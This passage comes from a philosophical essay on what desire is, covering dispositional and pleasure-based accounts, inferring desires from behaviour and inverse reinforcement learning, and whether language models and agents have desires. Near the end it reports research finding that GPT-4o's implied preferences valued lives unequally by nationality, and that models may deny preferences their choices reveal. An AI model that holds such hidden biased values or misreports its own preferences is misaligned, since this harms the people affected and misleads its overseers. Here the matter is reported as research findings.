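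Other critics question Lewis's assumptions. In *Desire Beyond Belief*, Hájek and Pettit (2004) point out a loophole if what counts as good depends partly on the agent's state of mind, since A° may then become a different proposition when she learns something. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) argues that Invariance is inconsistent with the standard form of the decision theory Lewis used. In that theory, anything the agent is already certain of has a value of zero because it is no longer news, much as a desire is said to die once the agent believes it is satisfied. Giving up Invariance doesn't save the simple view, however, and the same paper also refutes every version that allows only two levels of goodness.

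Lewis's argument threatens Gregory's account only if the strength of a person's desire to do something is just her confidence that she has a reason to do it. Gregory could say that the desire's strength also depends on how strong she thinks the reason is.

### Sugar and quinine

Timothy Schroeder holds that to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning. This unconscious process makes a creature more likely to repeat what led to a reward. His main argument is that a single brain system, which releases the chemical dopamine, causes the actions, the pleasures and some of the thoughts that we associate with desire. He therefore identifies desire with what this system does, much as chemists identify water with H2O.

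Schroeder's account has the strange consequence that a creature could want sunny days without enjoying them, minding the clouds or being inclined to do anything about the weather, provided that representations of sunshine drove its learning in the right way. Schroeder can reply that we have to discover what desire is, and that the answer may surprise us. But if we found a creature like this, it would be at least as natural to say that it learns without having the desire.

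Morillo thinks the activity of the same dopamine system *is* pleasure. In experiments published in 1998, Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson used a toxin to remove up to 99 percent of the dopamine from the parts of rats' brains most involved in reward. Such rats stop eating and drinking, and will starve unless someone feeds them through a tube. But they still licked their lips as healthy rats do when sugar solution was put into their mouths, and they gaped at bitter quinine. They could also still learn to dislike a sweet taste after it was paired with illness. Berridge and Robinson concluded that rats need dopamine for wanting rewards, but not for liking them or for learning new likes and dislikes. In later experiments, raising dopamine activity made rats work harder for sugar without making them lick their lips more.

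These results count strongly against Morillo's account. They are also a problem for the pleasure-based account in general, because a rat that is still disposed to enjoy sugar, but will starve beside a bowl of food, doesn't seem to want sugar. They are some evidence against Schroeder's account too, since one kind of learning survived when wanting apparently did not, though he could reply that his account is about a different kind. But lip-licking is only indirect evidence of pleasure, and the damaged rats also had trouble moving, so someone might say that the toxin had masked their desire for food. Berridge and Robinson's "wanting" is also narrower than ordinary desire. It is the pull of a reward or of something associated with it, and an addict can feel this pull toward a drug she would much rather not take.

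Neuroscientists now widely accept that wanting and liking can occur without each other. They still disagree about how far dopamine makes rewards attractive and how far it signals prediction errors, the differences between expected and actual rewards that an animal learns from.

### Close enough

Perhaps no single effect of desire is the essential one. Schwitzgebel (2012) argues in *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes* that to have any attitude is mainly to match, closely enough, the pattern of dispositions that ordinary people associate with it. A father who wants his daughter to do well in school tends to encourage her, feel disappointed when she fails, and make plans that help her. He needn't do all of this, just as an extravert needn't enjoy every party. Schwitzgebel gives feelings and thoughts as much weight as behaviour.

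Schwitzgebel's best argument is that we don't look any deeper than people's dispositions when we say what they want. He imagines aliens, the BetaHydrians, who trade two ounces of gold for one of molybdenum, picture the welcome they will get when they bring home plenty of molybdenum, and feel pleased after a good trade. We would say they valued molybdenum over gold before knowing anything about their brains. He thinks we should still say so even if they turned out to be made of balsa wood all the way through.

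He also thinks that wanting, valuing and believing good are often almost the same pattern. His neighbour Ethan had an expensive new pickup truck but went to community college because he couldn't afford a four-year college. If Ethan generally lived this way, we could say he wanted the truck more than a four-year college, valued it more, or thought it more important, with only slight differences of emphasis. If this is right, the dispute between Oddie and the dispositional account is partly about which part of one pattern to call the desire.

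Sometimes the pattern is mixed. In *A Dispositionalist Approach to Desire and Valuing*, Schwitzgebel describes a dieter who feels an urge to eat some chocolate cake, looks away from it, and sincerely says that he wants to refrain. We could ascribe two conflicting desires to him, but Schwitzgebel prefers just to describe the mixture. This is honest, but it means the account often yields no yes-or-no answer about whether someone wants something.

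Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) think that such descriptions leave out the explanation. In *Against dispositionalism*, they defend representationalism, the view that having a belief means standing in a certain relation to a mental representation, and they assume that other attitudes work similarly. Schwitzgebel describes a man who reads an email saying that a bridge is closed, drives towards it anyway, and remembers the email only when he gets there. Schwitzgebel says that the man is in between believing and not believing that the bridge is closed. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum say that he had stored the belief but failed to access it. They also think people store beliefs in separate fragments, which can contradict each other and influence different kinds of behaviour. They could similarly say that the sight of the cake activates one of the dieter's stored desires, while his deliberate planning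 draws on another.

Their view supports predictions that a list of dispositions does not. Someone who has stored the belief that there are eight planets should take longer to agree that there are fewer than 127 than to agree that there are eight, because she has to infer the first. Schwitzgebel can accept that people have such machinery, but he holds that it matters to whether they have a desire only because it supports the pattern of dispositions. A psychologist who wants to know why the dieter gives in at night but not at lunchtime will need to study the machinery, but can do so without deciding whether the word "desire" refers to it.

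### Knowing what one wants

We find out that a glass is fragile by dropping it or learning what it is made of, but Nora doesn't have to watch herself fill a kettle to know that she wants tea. Three claims each seem true but can't all be true: Nora knows some of her desires directly, nobody knows dispositions directly, and desires are dispositions.

One response is that Nora infers the disposition from something she can feel. Lauren Ashwell argues in Lauria and Deonna's collection that we know our desires through feelings of being drawn to act. Someone who knows that the gym would do her good, but also that she doesn't want to go, has noticed that she lacks this feeling. Ashwell takes this as evidence that desires are motivations and not evaluations. But Nora might feel drawn to the kitchen by hunger or boredom and mistake this for a desire for tea, so an inference from feelings seems less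 secure than her knowledge of what she wants usually is.

We could also say that some desires are conscious episodes rather than dispositions, and that Nora knows these by having them. Schwitzgebel disagrees, and calls a feeling of craving without the other dispositions a "wraith" of a desire. He explains how people know what they want by saying that the pattern of dispositions for wanting tea overlaps with the pattern for *believing* that one wants it. Both include being ready to say "I want tea", so anyone who fully matches the first already has much of the second. This works well for tea but less well for valuing one's marriage, where what a person says is only a small part of the pattern. Schwitzgebel expects people to be wrong about themselves quite often in such cases. That seems right, and it fits John, who didn't know why he went to the newspaper stand with the mirrors.

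### Four test cases

The table applies each account to Quinn's Radio Man, who turns on radios but sees nothing good in doing so; to Wendy, the Weather Watcher who loves snow but can't act; to a healthy, hungry rat; and to an imaginary machine that has no feelings and has learned from rewards to reach its charger by any route it represents as open. The table treats Scanlon's condition as a complete account of desire, though Scanlon himself does not.

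| To desire something is... | Radio Man | Wendy | Rat | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| to be disposed to bring it about | Yes | No, unless dispositions that can never show themselves count | Yes | Yes |
| to be disposed to take pleasure in it | No | Yes | Yes, if it feels pleasure | No |
| for it to appear good | No | Yes | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| to represent it as what ought to be | No | Probably | Doubtful | Doubtful |
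| to have one's attention drawn to reasons for it | No | Probably | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning | Only if radios drive his learning | Only if snow drives her learning | Yes | Yes |
| to believe one has a reason to act | No | No, since she knows she can't act | Perhaps only a drive | Only if it has such beliefs |
| to match the whole pattern closely enough | Partly | Mostly | Mostly | Partly |

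## Can an agent's desires be read from its behaviour?

On the dispositional account, we should be able to find out what people want by watching what they do in enough different circumstances. But what people do also depends on what they believe, so an observer who knows neither their beliefs nor their desires has to work out both from the same behaviour.

### Two umbrellas

Suppose Nora loses 1 unit of value from the nuisance of carrying an umbrella, and would lose L units from getting wet. If she goes without the umbrella, her expected loss is L multiplied by the probability she assigns to rain. She therefore carries the umbrella when this product is more than 1.

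Nora thinks there is an 80 percent chance of rain, but she doesn't much mind getting wet, so her L is 2. Her neighbour Omar thinks the chance is 20 percent, but he hates getting wet, so his L is 8. Multiplying the chance of rain by L gives 1.6 for both of them, so both take their umbrellas.

We couldn't tell Nora and Omar apart by making umbrellas heavier, because both would keep carrying them until the nuisance reached 1.6. From their behaviour we can infer only the product of the chance of rain and L, and a chance of 40 percent with an L of 4 would lead to the same choices. To tell them apart, we have to change what they believe. If both read a forecast and come to think the chance of rain is 30 percent, the products are 0.6 for Nora and 2.4 for Omar, so she leaves her umbrella at home and he takes his.

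This works only if they believe the forecast. If Nora distrusted it and still thought the chance of rain was 80 percent, she would take her umbrella, and we would wrongly conclude that her L was more than 3.3.

### Ramsey's coin

Frank Ramsey's essay "Truth and Probability" (1926) describes a way to measure a person's beliefs and desires together using only their choices between gambles. The method starts with an event that the person considers as likely as not and doesn't care about for its own sake. Suppose Nora prefers tea to coffee and doesn't care how a coin lands for its own sake. If she doesn't mind whether she gets tea on heads and coffee on tails or the other way round, she must think heads and tails are equally likely.

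We can now use the coin to measure how much an agent minds getting wet. Suppose a friend will drench the agent with a bucket of water if the coin lands heads. Nora would be indifferent between this gamble and carrying an umbrella, so L is 2 for her, because half of 2 is 1. Omar would much rather carry the umbrella. He would be indifferent only if the friend drenched him after three heads in a row, which has a chance of one in eight, so L is 8 for him. Dividing 1.6 by each value of L gives their beliefs about rain.

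The method assumes that a bucket of water is exactly as bad as rain, and that people choose whatever has the best expected result given their own beliefs and desires. Ramsey admitted that the second assumption doesn't fit all the facts, but he thought it a useful approximation.

David Lewis gave rationality a similar role in "Radical Interpretation" (1974). He supposes that we know every physical fact about a man, Karl, and asks how these facts determine what Karl believes, what he wants and what his words mean. One constraint is that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does, which both explanations of a 1.6 would satisfy. Another is that Karl should, roughly, believe and want what someone with his history ought to. If Nora saw black clouds from her window and Omar saw mostly blue sky, this constraint favours the right answer for each of them. Lewis thought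 that if two quite different interpretations ever satisfied all the constraints perfectly, this would only show that we hadn't found all the constraints yet, but he didn't prove that a complete set exists.

### Learning a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a program to choose actions that earn as much reward as possible over time. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, starts from behaviour and looks for a reward that would make that behaviour sensible. This is useful when a task is easier to demonstrate than to describe, such as scrambling an egg. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare it with methods that economists developed separately for inferring preferences. They cite a system that used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills and scenery.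 It improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent.

The problem has too many solutions, however. If the reward is zero everywhere, all behaviour is optimal, including the demonstrator's. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward on which the demonstrator's behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. Most later methods assume that people make random mistakes but choose better actions more often. This assumption rules out a reward of zero everywhere unless the behaviour is completely random. But it still allows a reward on which the agent likes each action to the degree that it tends to perform it, which fits the behaviour perfectly without explaining it.

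Many less trivial rewards fit too. Take any reward that fits, assign an arbitrary number h to each state of the world, and change the reward as follows:

```
new reward = old reward
             + β × (expected h of the next state)
             - h of the present state
```

Here β is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Suppose h is 5 in the courtyard and 0 everywhere else. The delivery robot now gets a bonus for entering the courtyard and a penalty for leaving it. After discounting, the two cancel exactly, so the routes compare with one another just as they did before.

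*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the standard result that behaviour in one environment identifies the reward only up to changes of this kind. According to *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025), whatever long-run value we choose for each state, exactly one reward makes the observed behaviour optimal with those values. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to much more general kinds of states and actions, and adds that we can also freely change the reward for anything with no chance of happening.

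The added term doesn't matter while the environment stays the same. But it depends on what each action led to in that environment, so two rewards that fit equally well there can predict different behaviour once the environment changes. Rawat and Rust mention an experiment in which Fu and colleagues trained simulated four-legged ants and then disabled two of their legs. An ant trained by a method that ties the reward to the original conditions failed completely. Another, trained by a method meant to separate the reward from those conditions, developed a new crawling gait.

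A change of environment can also supply the missing information, as the forecast did for Nora and Omar. Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that observing an agent in two sufficiently different environments identifies its reward up to a constant. Another solution is to assume the reward for one action in every state. In 2026, Lee and colleagues studied readers of serialised fiction, who can always stop, and set the reward for stopping to zero. Rawat and Rust warn that such an assumption is risky, because the model can still fit the behaviour perfectly when the assumption is wrong.

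To use these methods, we also need to know what the agent believes. Economists often assume that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. If the true chance of rain was 20 percent, this assumption would give the right L for Omar, but it would give an L of 8 for Nora, whose L is really 2. We can also assume the desire and infer the belief. Anderson and colleagues assumed that professional tennis players care only about winning the game, and inferred from the directions of their serves how they thought each direction affected their chances. This assumption is reasonable for professionals, but it would badly mislead us about Stampe's nervous server.

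### Someone who likes getting wet

All these results assume that the agent chooses well apart from random mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They explain behaviour by a reward together with a planner, a rule that turns rewards into behaviour and includes all the agent's biases. Any reward can then explain any behaviour, since the planner might ignore the reward.

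A more troubling explanation reverses both Nora's desires and her way of choosing. A hypothetical Anti-Nora enjoys getting wet as much as Nora dislikes it and also enjoys carrying an umbrella, but always chooses the option that is worst by her own standards. When she thinks there is an 80 percent chance of rain, leaving the umbrella at home is worth 1.6 to her and carrying it is worth 1, so she carries it. After the forecast, leaving it is worth only 0.6, so she leaves it. She will do what Nora does in every environment, so watching her for longer won't distinguish her from Nora.

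Looking for the simpler explanation does little to help us choose between Nora and Anti-Nora. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. By this measure the two are about equally simple, because turning one into the other takes only two minus signs.

Some useless explanations of an agent's behaviour are about as simple as any explanation can be. Any explanation that predicts the behaviour contains enough information to write that behaviour down, so it can't be much shorter than a description of the behaviour. A planner that ignores the reward and just reproduces the behaviour is hardly longer than this description. These results hold only for "reasonable" programming languages, since a contrived language could make any chosen explanation very short.

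Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less formally, that a sensible explanation of a person will be longer, because it has to include the strength of each of her biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. To explain each price fully, we would have to specify how much of it reflected what the buyer wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as rational, and that we can't get these from observation alone. They think people must already share some of these assumptions, since we often agree about who is being irrational.

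Anti-Nora is less of a problem than she seems. Engineers often write programs that minimise a cost function, and nobody thinks these programs want a high value and always fail to get it. On the dispositional account, Anti-Nora wants to stay dry, because that is what she is disposed to bring about. Lewis's demand for good reasons gives the same answer. On the pleasure-based account, she would differ from Nora in how she feels when it rains, but not in what she chooses.

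Ordinary failings are harder to deal with. Suppose a man says he wants to give up smoking but lights a cigarette every evening. The dispositional account allows for false beliefs, but he has none that matter. A dispositionalist can say that he has two conflicting desires and that the desire to smoke is stronger in the evening. Someone who wants to help him still has to decide whether to hand him a lighter, and that seems to require some assumption about which of his choices are mistakes.

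### Spoiled milk

If we ask people what they want, their answers may leave out a good deal. In *Getting what you want*, Grant and Phillips-Brown (2019) describe Millie, who says, while eating a chocolate chip cookie, that she wants to drink some milk but that the milk in the refrigerator is spoiled. She doesn't drink it, and they think she isn't even disposed to.

Philosophers commonly assume that someone who wants to drink milk has a desire that is satisfied whenever she drinks milk. People are also plausibly disposed to do what they believe will satisfy their desires. Together these claims imply that Millie is disposed to drink the spoiled milk, since she believes it is the only milk she can get. Grant and Phillips-Brown keep the second claim and reject the first. In their view, only some ways of drinking milk would satisfy Millie's desire, and the words "wants to drink milk" don't specify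 which.

Grant and Phillips-Brown argue that what Millie says is strictly true, and that she isn't just speaking loosely. They compare her with Brigitte, who lives just outside Paris but tells people at a party in London that she lives in Paris. If someone points out where she really lives, Brigitte has to take it back. Millie is more like Yannick, who says he lives in Paris and lives in the Marais, a district of the city. If someone tells Millie that she actually wants *fresh* milk, she doesn't have to take anything back, because she wants to drink milk and wants to drink fresh milk.

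Another possibility is that Millie is disposed to drink the spoiled milk, but her desire not to be sick masks the disposition. This explanation fits Portia, who longs for a Porsche but doesn't buy one because it would bankrupt her. Grant and Phillips-Brown reply that the spoiled milk has none of the qualities Millie likes in milk, so there is nothing for her other desires to outweigh.

Grant and Phillips-Brown's example of Trina is more convincing. She wants to have a tree planted in her backyard by tonight, to hide her neighbour's plastic replica of Michelangelo's *David*, but she thinks the only trees available today are bonsais. She wouldn't mind having a bonsai planted, yet she does nothing to get one. She has no contrary desire that could be masking a disposition to get one. Trina wants a tree only to hide the statue, so a bonsai doesn't interest her. This could be raised as an objection,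 but it supports their conclusion, because it explains why "wants to have a tree planted" doesn't specify what would satisfy her.

Stalnaker has been counted among the philosophers who assume that anyone who wants something is disposed to do whatever she believes will bring it about. Suppose Millie wants to drink milk but wouldn't drink milk that has gone off. Stalnaker's definition wrongly implies that she doesn't want to drink milk, because she isn't disposed to do everything she believes would result in her drinking it. The dispositional account can avoid this problem if it takes the content of a desire from the person's dispositions and not from the words we use to report it. But an observer still needs words or numbers to describe the desire. A reward of one point for every glass of milk might fit everything Millie does while her milk is fresh, but it would wrongly predict that she drinks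 it after it goes off.

### A mouse on ice

To find out exactly what Millie wants, we could offer her different kinds of milk and see what she does. Several recent definitions of agency and intention rely on experiments like this.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

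Their main example is a mouse that can go left or right across some ice. The cheese is on the right nine times out of ten, and the mouse slips to the wrong side a quarter of the time, so it does best to set off to the right. If we change the ice so that the mouse slips more often than not, and give it time to learn this, it will set off to the left. It will also adapt if we move the cheese.

We can also test whether the mouse wants to be on the right for its own sake (an intrinsic desire) or only as a means to getting cheese (an instrumental desire). Suppose the mouse is equally likely to get cheese wherever it ends up. If it then stops adapting to changes in the ice, its desire to be on the right was instrumental.

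By this definition a thermostat is not an agent, because it would carry on as before if someone altered the heater so that it cooled the room. The thermostat and its designers together do count as an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning, where the training process is an agent but the finished program, which has stopped learning, generally is not. The delivery robot probably counts as an agent only together with its programmer, because it follows the same rules whether it goes through the corridor or the courtyard.

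Kenton and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, their experiments correctly identify the agents in a system and what each one values. One assumption is that the agents maximise expected utility. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that observation can't justify this kind of assumption. Another is that the agents can respond appropriately to every change the experimenter makes, so they have to find out about each change, just as Nora had to believe the forecast.

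MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, treat the pursuit of a goal as a matter of degree. They measure how much better we can predict a system by supposing that it has a certain goal than by guessing at random. Suppose a mouse goes towards the cheese 80 percent of the time. The best prediction based on the goal gives each move towards the cheese a probability of 0.8, while a random guess gives it 0.5. They score a prediction by the average natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened:

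```
goal-based prediction:  0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2  =  -0.50
random guess:           ln 0.5                       =  -0.69
goal-directedness:      -0.50 - (-0.69)              =   0.19
```

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese and a mouse that always runs away from it both score 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options, though MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give the second mouse a negative score. A system always scores zero for a goal it can't affect, so Wendy the Weather Watcher would score zero for snow, however much she loved it.

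The score depends heavily on which possible goals we consider. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does, so we have to exclude such goals. If we leave out what the system really wants, its score may be misleadingly low. The measure also can't always separate ends from means. If an agent can affect next week only through what happens tomorrow, it will seem at least as goal-directed about tomorrow as about next week.

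### The covered walkway

Similar experiments can help distinguish what an agent intends from what it merely foresees. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, propose that an agent intended to cause an outcome if some alternative action would have been just as good for the agent had it guaranteed that outcome too. In their example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He would have no reason to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, so he intended to get the money. But he would still want to start it if Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he didn't intend to destroy the car.

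This definition also handles the case of the dentist's patient, which some BDI logics had trouble with. She would still rather have her tooth filled if she were going to be in the same pain at home, so she doesn't intend the pain, even if she is certain of it. The definition also gives the right answers for Bratman's bombers. If the children were going to die anyway, Terror Bomber could stay at his base, since their deaths would terrorise the population just as well, so he intends the deaths. Strategic Bomber would still need to destroy the munitions plant, so he doesn't intend them.

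Sometimes no single reason is enough to make someone act. Alice gives to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to reduce her tax bill, but would keep her money if she got only one of these benefits. Ward and colleagues therefore allow several outcomes to pass the test together if no smaller group of them would pass. The newsletter she also receives from the charity isn't part of any such group.

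What is "just as good" for an agent depends on its beliefs and desires, which we may not know. Ward and colleagues therefore also give a behavioural definition, which they have tried out on language models. In this version, we guarantee the outcome and see whether the agent changes what it does. They prove that the two definitions agree if the agent makes the best choice after every such intervention and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. Without these conditions, almost anything that reacts to changes may count as having intentions under the behavioural definition.

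Suppose someone builds a covered walkway from Nora's door to her office, so she will stay dry with or without an umbrella. Carrying one still has a disutility of 1, but leaving it at home now has none, so she leaves it. We can conclude that she had been carrying it to stay dry. Carrying it also makes her arm ache, and the disutility of 1 includes that ache. If there were no walkway and her arm were going to ache anyway, leaving the umbrella at home would have a disutility of 1.6 plus that of the ache, while carrying it would still have a disutility of 1. She would still carry it, so she didn't intend the ache.

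Omar would respond to both changes in the same way. The experiment shows that he and Nora want the same thing, but we would still need the forecast to find out which of them minds the rain more.

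## Do language models have desires?

The umbrella experiments assume that Nora and Omar want something. We can't assume this of a language model, and it isn't always clear which system the desires would belong to.

A bare language model takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to each word that could come next. Given "The cat sat on the", it might give "mat" a high probability and "banana" a low one. A program picks a likely word, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A chat assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, uses a model that has been trained further, with ratings of its answers, to reply helpfully. The case for desires is strongest for language agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan and act, usually with stored memories and goals.

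### A party in Smallville

In 2023, Park and colleagues built Smallville, a simulated town whose residents are language agents. Each agent starts with a short written biography that includes its goals. The program records what happens to the agent in a file called the memory stream, picks out the important entries, and has the language model write a plan for the day. One agent's goal was to plan a Valentine's Day party. It invited every resident, asked what they would like to do there, and used their answers in its plans.

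Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue in *AI Wellbeing* (2025) that such an agent has desires on most accounts of desire. It fits Stalnaker's definition because it was disposed to act in ways that would tend to produce a party if its beliefs were true. If desires are inner representations that cause behaviour, the sentence about the party in the agent's files could be one. The agent also has desires under Lewis's method of defining mental states by their roles, because its designers gave the sentences in its files roughly the roles that beliefs and desires have in folk psychology. The main exceptions are accounts that require feelings or tie desire to the details of human psychology.

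One successful party is limited evidence of a disposition. We would also want to know whether the agent would have looked for another venue if the first had closed. But the agent does better than the delivery robot on McDermott's test. Renaming the robot's goal `G0034` changes nothing, but if we replaced "party" with "G0034" throughout the Smallville agent's files, the agent would probably stop sending sensible invitations, because the language model responds to the word "party" much as English speakers do.

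### Othello and the ultimatum game

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein consider separately whether language models and chat assistants have internal states that represent the world and whether they have stable dispositions to act.

Researchers have found strong evidence that language models have internal representations. For example, one team trained a language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without describing the rules or the board. They then trained a separate program to work out the position from the model's internal activity alone, which it did with an error rate of only 1.7 percent. In other experiments, changing such internal states changed what a model wrote.

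The evidence about action is weaker. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and neither gets anything if the other player, the responder, refuses. One version of ChatGPT tended to offer more if it had already played the responder, while a later version offered the same amount either way. Goldstein and Levinstein think this kind of behaviour suggests planning, but it doesn't show what either version was trying to achieve.

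Coding agents are a better example. They divide a job into parts, write a plan, run tests and try something else when the tests fail. It is natural to say that such an agent wants to meet the user's specification. Goldstein and Levinstein hesitate to say this because the goal comes from the user, but a battalion commander's goals come from his orders, and he can still want to achieve them. Goldstein and Levinstein also point out that many agents start each session with no memory of the last one. That would make the agents' desires brief, but it wouldn't show that they have none. A more serious worry is that an agent's training, the developer's instructions and the user's request, among other things, all shape its behaviour at once, and none of them clearly takes priority. The agent may therefore have a mix of tendencies and no unified set of goals.

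### Coffee, Balzac and gravity

According to interpretationism, a pattern in a system's overall behaviour is enough for it to have desires, whatever is going on inside. Lederman and Mahowald explain in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) that, on this view, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if supposing that it has them explains its behaviour well. A good explanation makes accurate predictions, covers many situations and is easy to use. Saying that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground is easy, but doesn't help us predict when it will fall. If we know that a friend wants coffee, we can predict that she will buy some, stop wanting it after several cups, and perhaps want more tomorrow.

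Suppose we tell a model that Lu is a professor of French history, and it responds that Lu teaches students, holds office hours and reads French. We could in principle explain this by the model's training data and internal calculations, but it is far easier to suppose that the model believes what we told it. If its answers about Lu were wildly inconsistent, this supposition would stop being useful. If its answers on every topic were that inconsistent, an interpretationist would say it had no beliefs.

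Lederman and Mahowald also argue from the way models introduce new names. In one example, a model writes a story that calls Robespierre "Marion Starlight". On a standard theory, a speaker can introduce a name only by intending it to refer to someone, so if this name refers to Robespierre, the model apparently had an intention. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) instead argues that literal meaning requires certain intentions, that language models can't plausibly have them, and that what models write therefore has no literal meaning. The choice between these arguments depends on whether we are more confident that "Marion Starlight" refers to Robespierre or that the model intended nothing.

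These arguments have little bearing on desire. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, adopts a similar view of attitudes and concludes that chat assistants have a great many beliefs but only one basic desire. ChatGPT told him that Balzac got married in Berdychiv, that he was therefore not in Rome on his wedding day, and that a fan who wanted to see where he married should go to Berdychiv. (In another trial, it said he got married in Paris.) Frankish thinks we could have predicted these answers only by supposing that ChatGPT believed Balzac got married in Berdychiv. But he sees no reason to think it wanted to inform anyone. People want to communicate because other people can help them meet their needs, and a language model has no needs. In his view, it wants only to play the "chat game", in which the player responds to text as a cooperative human speaker would.

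Frankish compares chat assistants with a chess computer, which we can treat as wanting to play chess. Neither has needs, so a lack of needs can't rule out a desire if ascribing one helps us predict what a system will do. Frankish also says we credit people with many desires because what they say is connected with much else they do. A coding agent that edits files and runs tests has more of these connections than the chat assistants he was discussing, so it may have more desires by his standard.

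List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, argues more generally that we have good reason to ascribe desires to many AI systems, because we can't adequately explain what they do without mentioning their goals. He defines a desire as a representation of a state to be achieved, or a ranking of such states. Interpretationists think that a system's having desires consists in its behavior being explicable by its goals. List treats the explanation's success only as evidence of desires, just as the success of explanations that mention gravity is evidence that gravity exists. Our ability to describe the system's low-level calculations as well is no objection, since we could describe Nora's neurons too.

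Some critics say that models answer too inconsistently to have stable beliefs or desires. In reply, List argues that a system trained to predict text would benefit from an accurate map of the world, so training may well give it one. This is a good reply about beliefs but not about desires, because a system can predict what people will say without wanting what they want. His case for desires depends on how much of a system's behavior we can explain by attributing goals to it, so it is stronger for a coding agent than for a language model on its own.

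### Playing Macbeth

A language model will write as a pirate or a therapist if someone asks it to. If we tell it that it is a woman named Nora who wants tea, it will write eagerly about tea, and it will write just as eagerly about coffee if we change the word. An actor playing Macbeth doesn't want to be king of Scotland, and perhaps a model's apparent desires likewise belong only to the character it is playing. This could also be true of the helpful assistant, which may only be the role that developers have trained the model to play by default.

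Actors do want something, though, if only to perform well. Frankish could say that the model wants to play the chat game, whatever part the game calls for. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a model may have a stable goal such as pleasing the user. It might then say things it doesn't believe, so inconsistent answers could be a sign that it is lying rather than that it lacks beliefs. But almost any compliant answer could count as an attempt to please. To test the suggestion, we would need cases where pleasing the user and playing the assigned part require different answers.

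Goldstein and Levinstein also suggest that each conversation may produce a separate agent. The agent playing chess with someone wants to win and has no interest in poetry, even if the same model is writing poems in another conversation. On this view, the desires belong to the character the model is playing, not to the model itself. This is less strange if the character can take real actions. An actor playing Macbeth doesn't kill anyone, and he would leave the stage if the theatre caught fire. But if an agent playing a character called Nora ordered tea from a real shop, and tried another shop when the first had run out, the dispositional account would imply that something in the system wanted tea.

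It is harder to say what that something is. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini don't want to ascribe desires to characters in a novel, even if the novelist works out what each would do given their beliefs and desires. They suggest that a thing has no desires of its own if we can explain its behaviour only through someone else's thoughts about that behaviour, as with a marionette and its puppeteer. But a Smallville agent acts as it does because a language model works out what someone with its goals would do. If the model has beliefs about what the agent will do, the agent looks like a marionette. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could reply that the model is part of the agent. They compare it to the cerebral cortex, and Nora's desires are still her own even though her brain controls her behaviour.

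### Ten lives for one

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) found in *Utility Engineering* that models' preferences were more coherent than we might expect if models only played parts. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them, answering only "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers.

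They then looked for the scores that best fitted each model's choices. Each outcome has an average score μ and a variance σ², which allows for inconsistent answers:

```
P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μx - μy) / √(σx² + σy²) )
```

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the difference between the scores into a probability. If x scores 1 more than y on average, and each score has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 percent of the time.

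Such scores fitted the choices of larger models better. Larger models were also less likely to have cyclic preferences, such as preferring x to y, y to z, and z to x. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of sets of three outcomes, but the rate for the largest models was below 1 percent. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest score more than 60 percent of the time. Some preferences were disturbing. The scores for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, though it may deny having such preferences if asked directly.

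Combining the two orders can hide a model's sensitivity to how a question is presented. A model that always answered "A" would seem indifferent between all the outcomes, when it was actually ignoring them. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tested models' cultural values and found that their preferences were very unstable across formats. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) found that models' stated preferences generally matched their choices in a virtual environment, but in a second experiment changes to the set-up generally changed their responses. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) proposes a way to measure the gap between the principles a model states and those that govern its choices in detailed scenarios. The comparison excludes Claude, Anthropic's model, because its answers were too neutral to give consistent stated preferences.

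Human choices also depend on irrelevant details, as the experiment with social security numbers showed. Some instability is therefore compatible with having desires. Whether a model has desires depends on how unstable its preferences are and on whether the stable ones affect what it does.

### A prize for the best essay

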